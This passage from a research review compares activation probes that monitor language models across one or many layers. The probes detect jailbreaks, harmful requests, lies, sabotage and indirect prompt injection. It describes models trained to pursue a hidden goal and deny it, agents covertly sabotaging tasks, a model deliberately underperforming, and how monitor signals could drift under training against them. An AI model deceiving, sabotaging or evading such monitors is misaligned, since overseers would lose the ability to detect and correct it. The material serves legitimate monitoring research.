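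Using both readings reduced errors in a system built by Weng and colleagues, which decides, before the model answers, whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both. The error rate, averaged over successful jailbreaks and two kinds of needless refusal, was 38% with the recognition score alone, 35% with the refusal score alone and 30% with both.

A monitor that reads a late layer must also read it at the right token. In six models that reason in writing before they answer, harm remained readable throughout the reasoning, but MLPs added little refusal signal a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. The refusal signal jumped only at the start of the answer. A low refusal score in the middle of the reasoning therefore doesn't indicate that the model will comply. Once the answer has begun, its text may reveal a refusal just as well, so the late-layer reading is most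 useful just before the answer's first word.

### Whether a monitor needs a signal that the model uses

An operator who only wants to detect harmful requests might not care whether the most readable layer drives behaviour. A monitor's score only has to correlate with harm, and it can do so whether or not the model acts on the signal being read. On the 62 prompts in *SafeDepth*, a probe could read a signal that the model failed to act on. Those are the cases in which an operator most needs an alarm, and a probe that tracked the model's decision instead might have missed them.

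During further training, damaging a signal that contributes to good answers raises the loss, which creates pressure to keep it. A signal that the model does not use lacks this protection, so it may drift or disappear without any visible change in behaviour. The probe-only features that Tiwari and colleagues found would be vulnerable in this way, because they affect the probe's score much more than the model's answers. Training a model to avoid a monitor's alarms could cause the same problem, since changing those features would lower the score with little effect on the answers.

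The evidence from harmful requests partly favours the operator. Harm was already readable in the base models, and tuning changed the writing of refusals much more than it changed this readability. Predicting ordinary text may be enough to preserve the signal, because what follows a dangerous request usually differs from what follows a harmless one. The signal can therefore be useful to the model even if it plays no part in refusing.

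But Weng and colleagues trained new probes for each model, so their results show that the information survived tuning, but not whether a probe trained before tuning would still find it. A direct test would build two probes before further training, one on features that affect the model's answers and one on features that do not, and apply both unchanged afterwards. If the reply is right, the second probe should lose more of its accuracy.

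## Monitors built for use: one layer or many

A company that runs a monitor on live traffic has to choose the monitor's depth before knowing which attacks or lies will occur. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both described monitors for their own models in January 2026. Google DeepMind's probes read one layer, while Anthropic's main design joins the activations of every layer.

### One middle layer in Gemini

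In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that request help with cyberattacks. They investigated four techniques, none of which concerns depth: varying how a probe combines tokens, searching automatically for new probe designs, passing uncertain cases to a language model, and training many copies of a probe from different random starting points.

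They concentrated on tokens because probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. The simplest design averages the probe's score over all n tokens:

f = (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j

Suppose a probe scores each token in a 10,000-token prompt. In the prompt, 50 consecutive tokens form a request for malware and score +4 each, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.975, so a probe that uses this average classifies the prompt as harmless. One of the new designs averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, which is +4 here. Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, which have more harmless passages that could score high, but averaging within each window reduces that risk.

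The best probes performed about as well as classifiers that prompt Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to judge each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of prompts with intermediate scores to Flash lowered the error rate further, though the error bars were wide. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes informed by these findings. A probe on one middle layer can therefore be a useful monitor, but the comparison with language models doesn't show whether another layer, or several together, would do better.

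### Every layer in Claude

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its linear probe joins the activation vectors from all layers end to end:

ψ = [h_1; h_2; …; h_L], p = sigmoid(w·ψ + b)

The probe has a separate weight for every activation at every layer. Anthropic's researchers trained probes on different numbers of layers in Claude Sonnet 4 and compared their attack success rates, meaning the share of attacks that obtained harmful content without triggering an alarm. They set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe trained on all the layers had the lowest rate, about 1.4%.

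This is good evidence for joining layers, because the model, the task and the way of reading tokens stayed the same. The data are about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges. If the rate includes all of them, 1.4% is about 100 successful attacks, with a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other.

The researchers also had to train the probe with labels that each cover a whole exchange, although it scores every token. A harmful exchange may begin with harmless small talk, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that small talk as harmless. The researchers therefore averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens and weighted each token's loss in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score. A token with an averaged score of +3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of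 −3, so low scores before the harmful part add little to the loss. On a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm. Both changes lowered the attack success rate.

In the production system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate language model. The final score gives 55% weight to the probe and 45% to that model. In a month-long trial, the system scored real traffic without blocking any of it. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The system used about an eighth as much computing power as an earlier version with two language models and no probe.

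People paid to attack the production system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier version. The earlier rate would give about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be chance. The saving in computation is much better established than any gain in security.

### What a probe costs

A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2Ld operations per token for L layers of width d. The example in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses 46 layers and a width of 4,096, which gives

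2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000

A language model uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many as the probe. Doubling both the depth and the width in the example would raise the probe's total to 1.5 million, still a tiny fraction of the classifier's. Reading a single layer would take only 8,192 operations, but the difference is too small to matter.

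Storing activations for training costs more. At two bytes per number, a 100,000-token prompt in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 0.8 gigabytes for one layer and 26 gigabytes for all 32. Kramár and colleagues loaded stored activations and found that training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much for similar results. Anthropic's researchers instead recomputed the activations during training, which they found faster than moving them in and out of storage. This also let them test several probes on the same activations.

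### Six layers and four probe designs

Hollinsworth and colleagues built a dataset called FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings) to train probes to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that a model believes to be false. It has 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups. About three-quarters add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", to a conversation from an existing dataset. Each conversation can then end in "Yes" or "No", and this final reply is a lie if it misdescribes the earlier answer, as "Yes" does when that answer was false. To succeed on these examples, a probe has to detect the mismatch between the final reply and the earlier answer, so detecting only false answers or only the word "Yes" isn't enough.

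The other transcripts include deception games, models under pressure to lie, and assistants that misreport what a tool returned. A check against a stronger model's judgements gave an estimated label error rate of 0.74%. But most of the material is artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning.

All the probes read six layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of the depth. There are four designs:

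- *Linear ensemble.* A separate linear probe reads the last token at each layer, and the final score averages their outputs.
- *MLP ensemble.* This works in the same way, with a small neural network in place of each linear probe.
- *EFC (early-fusion covariance).* At each token, the probe joins the vectors from the six layers and shrinks the result to a short list of numbers. It then calculates the average of these numbers over the tokens and how they vary together. A linear classifier turns both into a score.
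- *Axial.* A small transformer reads a grid of activations, with tokens along one side and layers along the other.

The axial probe works in five steps:

1. It shrinks the vector in each cell of the grid to 256 numbers and adds a learned code for the layer. It also adds an extra summary cell for each token.
2. Each cell takes in information from cells at the same layer, for the same token and earlier ones. A small network then processes each cell separately.
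3. Each cell takes in information from the other layers at the same token, both shallower and deeper. Another small network processes the result.
4. The probe repeats steps 2 and 3 three more times, with new weights each time.
5. It calculates the score from the summary cell of the last token.

Alternating directions requires fewer comparisons than letting every cell attend to every other cell. For 100 tokens and six layers, leaving out the summary cells, the full grid would need 600², or 360,000, comparisons per round. The axial probe needs 6 × 100² + 100 × 6², or 63,600. Information can still travel between any layer and any later token in two moves. For example, the probe can compare a fact the model represented at 42% depth during the question with an answer it represented at 80% depth several tokens later.

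For a model of width 4,096, the axial probe has about 7.3 million parameters, compared with 24,582 for all six linear probes together. It applies most of them to every cell, so it needs roughly 100 million operations per token. That is far more than a linear probe needs, but only about 1% of what a classifier with 4 billion parameters needs.

### The same denial from two models

The hardest test for a monitor that reads only text is a sentence that is a lie from one model and honest from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a Qwen model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny having this goal. A second model, trained to hide something else, truthfully denied having the Bird Labs goal. After the researchers removed the written reasoning, the two models' transcripts had the same structure. The axial probe still separated the lies from the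 honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest denials.

Two models can differ in ways unrelated to lying, so it is useful to test the probe within one model as well. The Bird Labs model pursued its goal only when the system prompt described the user as a business customer. With free-tier users, it behaved like the original model, and its denials were arguably sincere. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of the same kind of denial to free users. The denials to free users still tended to score higher than other honest answers (AUROC 0.745), so the probe may partly respond to the topic, or the model may retain some trace of the goal.

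The researchers also tested the probes on sabotage by AI agents. In SHADE-Arena and BashArena, an agent carries out an ordinary task and, in some runs, a harmful one that the user never asked for. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for "No." with its score for "Yes." The best AUROCs were 0.987 and 0.980, slightly ahead of the strongest monitors that read the agent's actions as text but did not see its reasoning (0.977 and 0.976).

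### Whether the extra layers deserve the credit

Unlike the ensembles, the axial and EFC probes combine the layers before giving a score and read many tokens instead of one. They can also represent more complex patterns than the linear ensemble. All four designs use all six layers, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of adding layers.

The results also depend on the model. The table shows the share of steps that each probe flagged in SHADE-Arena from the start of the sabotage onwards, with thresholds set so that each probe also flagged 1% of innocent steps. Kimi K3 and the Nemotron-3 models are open-weight language models.

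| Agent | Linear ensemble | MLP ensemble | EFC | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16.4% | 30.5% | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 39.2% | 29.1% | 29.9% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1% | 28.6% | 32.9% | 38.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7% | 23.2% | 3.2% | 9.0% |

A single probe that combined layers and tokens had nearly four times the linear ensemble's recall on Kimi K3, but the linear ensemble was the best of the four designs on Nemotron-3 Ultra. The designs performed about equally well on denials by eight models with hidden goals, with median AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.91.

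Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the axial probe with linear probes on single layers, using seven of these models and no follow-up question. The median AUROC was 0.94 for the axial probe and between 0.74 and 0.86 for linear probes at the four deeper layers. Some of that gap must come from the axial probe reading more tokens or having a more flexible design. But on the model trained to do badly at mathematics, the axial probe reached only 0.70, below the 0.79 of the best single-layer probe. Training an axial probe on one layer, with the same tokens, would show how much the other five layers contribute.

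### Prompt injection and reasoning steps

Monitors that read a single layer do very well on some tasks, such as detecting indirect prompt injections. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an agent reads while working for someone else. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained a linear probe at each layer of eight models to detect whether the latest tool result contained such instructions. Each probe read only the token just before the agent's reply.

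The best layer for each model reached an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks, agent instructions and kinds of task, none of which appeared in the training data. That leaves little room for extra layers to help. The researchers picked each model's best layer using the same test examples, which makes the scores slightly optimistic, but the signal usually extended over several neighbouring layers.

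The best depth was layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, layer 18 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B and layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. A depth that works well in one model may therefore work poorly in another. Dong and colleagues suggest testing every layer on a small labelled sample from the model in question.

Other tasks seem to benefit from more layers. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, studied which steps in a model's written reasoning matter. They counted a step as important if the model could no longer reach the right answer without it. A small neural network identified important steps with at least about 80% accuracy, using activations from all layers averaged over each step's tokens.

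Probes that predicted the importance of a reasoning step from a single layer of a DeepSeek model had similar accuracies, but none matched a probe that read all the layers. Some of the single-layer probes also averaged over all the tokens of a step, so differences in token position don't explain the gap, but the full probe did have many more adjustable weights. The researchers conclude that each layer contains much of the signal and that the remaining layers help with the most ambiguous steps. The result may not carry over to detecting deception, which is a different target.

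### When more layers should help

Using several layers makes the most obvious sense when a monitor has several targets. Probes for a deceptive persona, harmful responses and harmful requests have often worked best at different depths, so a single layer would have to be a compromise. Combining layers also means the developer doesn't have to choose one on limited evidence. For one of Tsatsos's models, the chosen layer varied widely with the training prompts.

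The change between two layers can itself be a signal. Since each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the difference between the vectors at layers a and b is exactly what the layers in between wrote:

h_b − h_a = u_(a+1) + … + u_b

A linear probe on both layers can measure this difference by giving the layers opposite weights. Suppose a prompt's topic affects the score equally at both layers, but only the later layer contains information about lying. Subtracting the earlier score from the later one removes the topic's effect and leaves the information about lying. Mohammad and Bayazıt's classifier used such changes across layers, but it gained only about one point over the best single layer.

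A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the score at each of two layers has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the two noises is ρ, and lies score higher than honest answers by d_1 at one layer and d_2 at the other. The best weighted sum separates the two groups by

d′² = (d_1² − 2ρ·d_1·d_2 + d_2²) / (1 − ρ²)

The table uses a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for layers that share much of the same running total.

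| Separation at the two layers | AUROC of the better layer | AUROC of the average score | AUROC of the best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.921 | 0.927 | 0.927 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.921 | 0.766 | 0.999 |

A second layer adds almost nothing if it contains the same signal as the first. If it contains no signal, it is useless alone but very valuable for measuring the noise in the first. Averaging the two layers' scores loses this benefit and does worse than using the better layer alone. This is one reason an ensemble of separate probes can miss a signal that a joint probe detects.

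The gain in the second row is an upper limit. The later layer has thousands of activations, and if the topic can also be read from some of them, a probe on that layer can subtract it without using an earlier layer.

A linear probe that reads several layers together still can't detect a mismatch between a statement's truth, stored at one layer, and the answer the model is about to give, stored at another, because it only computes a weighted sum. The axial probe and the small network used for reasoning steps can detect the mismatch because they apply nonlinear operations to the combined layers.

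### When more layers should not help

Neighbouring layers mostly repeat each other. Layer 17's running total is layer 16's plus one more addition, so the first row of the table is often the realistic case. Six layers spread across the network are likely to provide more information than six in a row.

Each extra layer also makes it easier for the probe to fit chance patterns in its training data. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters if it reads one layer and 131,073 if it reads all 32. If 10,000 examples were labeled by coin toss, a probe on one layer would almost certainly fail to fit them all. A probe on all 32 layers could normally fit every one, so it can score perfectly in training without having learned anything about lies.

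Dong and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem even with single layers. With small training sets, AUROC rose quickly on the training data but lagged on unfamiliar attacks, and more examples narrowed the gap. Their probe for Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.909 on unfamiliar attacks with only 256 examples. A developer with so little data would have reason to stay with one layer or a few.

A large dataset makes joining layers safer. Anthropic's researchers found that the all-layer probe stopped improving after about a quarter of their training exchanges. The axial probe also limits the problem by shrinking each layer's activations before combining them, and EFC by shrinking the joined vector, but both still have millions of weights to fit.

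### What more layers cannot repair

A probe that reads every layer still learns only from its training examples. Goyal and colleagues' probes combined up to six depths and detected instructed lies almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on wrong answers under harm pressure. Kramár and colleagues had a similar problem with long prompts and concluded that they needed both a better way of combining tokens and more varied training data. Their methods also did little to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

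In the FIBS experiments, increasing the training set from about 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts raised the AUROC on SHADE-Arena for all four designs on all three agents tested, though three of the twelve gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The MLP ensemble on Kimi K3 gained 0.175, more than most of the differences between designs. The number of groups mattered less. With 39,000 transcripts, using all 28 groups instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. Many of the groups share the same follow-up format, so this result doesn't show that variety is unimportant in general.

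A threshold can also fail on new material even when the probe ranks false answers above honest ones almost perfectly. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. On Kimi K3, all four designs had an AUROC of at least 0.98. With thresholds set to flag 5% of honest FIBS transcripts, the axial and EFC probes caught every false answer and flagged no honest ones, but the MLP ensemble caught 43% of the false answers and the linear ensemble 17%. An operator could correct this by setting a new threshold using labelled answers of the new kind, if any are available.

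No choice of layers helps if the model doesn't hold the relevant belief when the monitor runs. The Bird Labs model had its hidden goal only with business customers. An auditor who questioned it as a free user would have found almost no trace of the goal at any depth, and would have had to change the conversation to make it appear.
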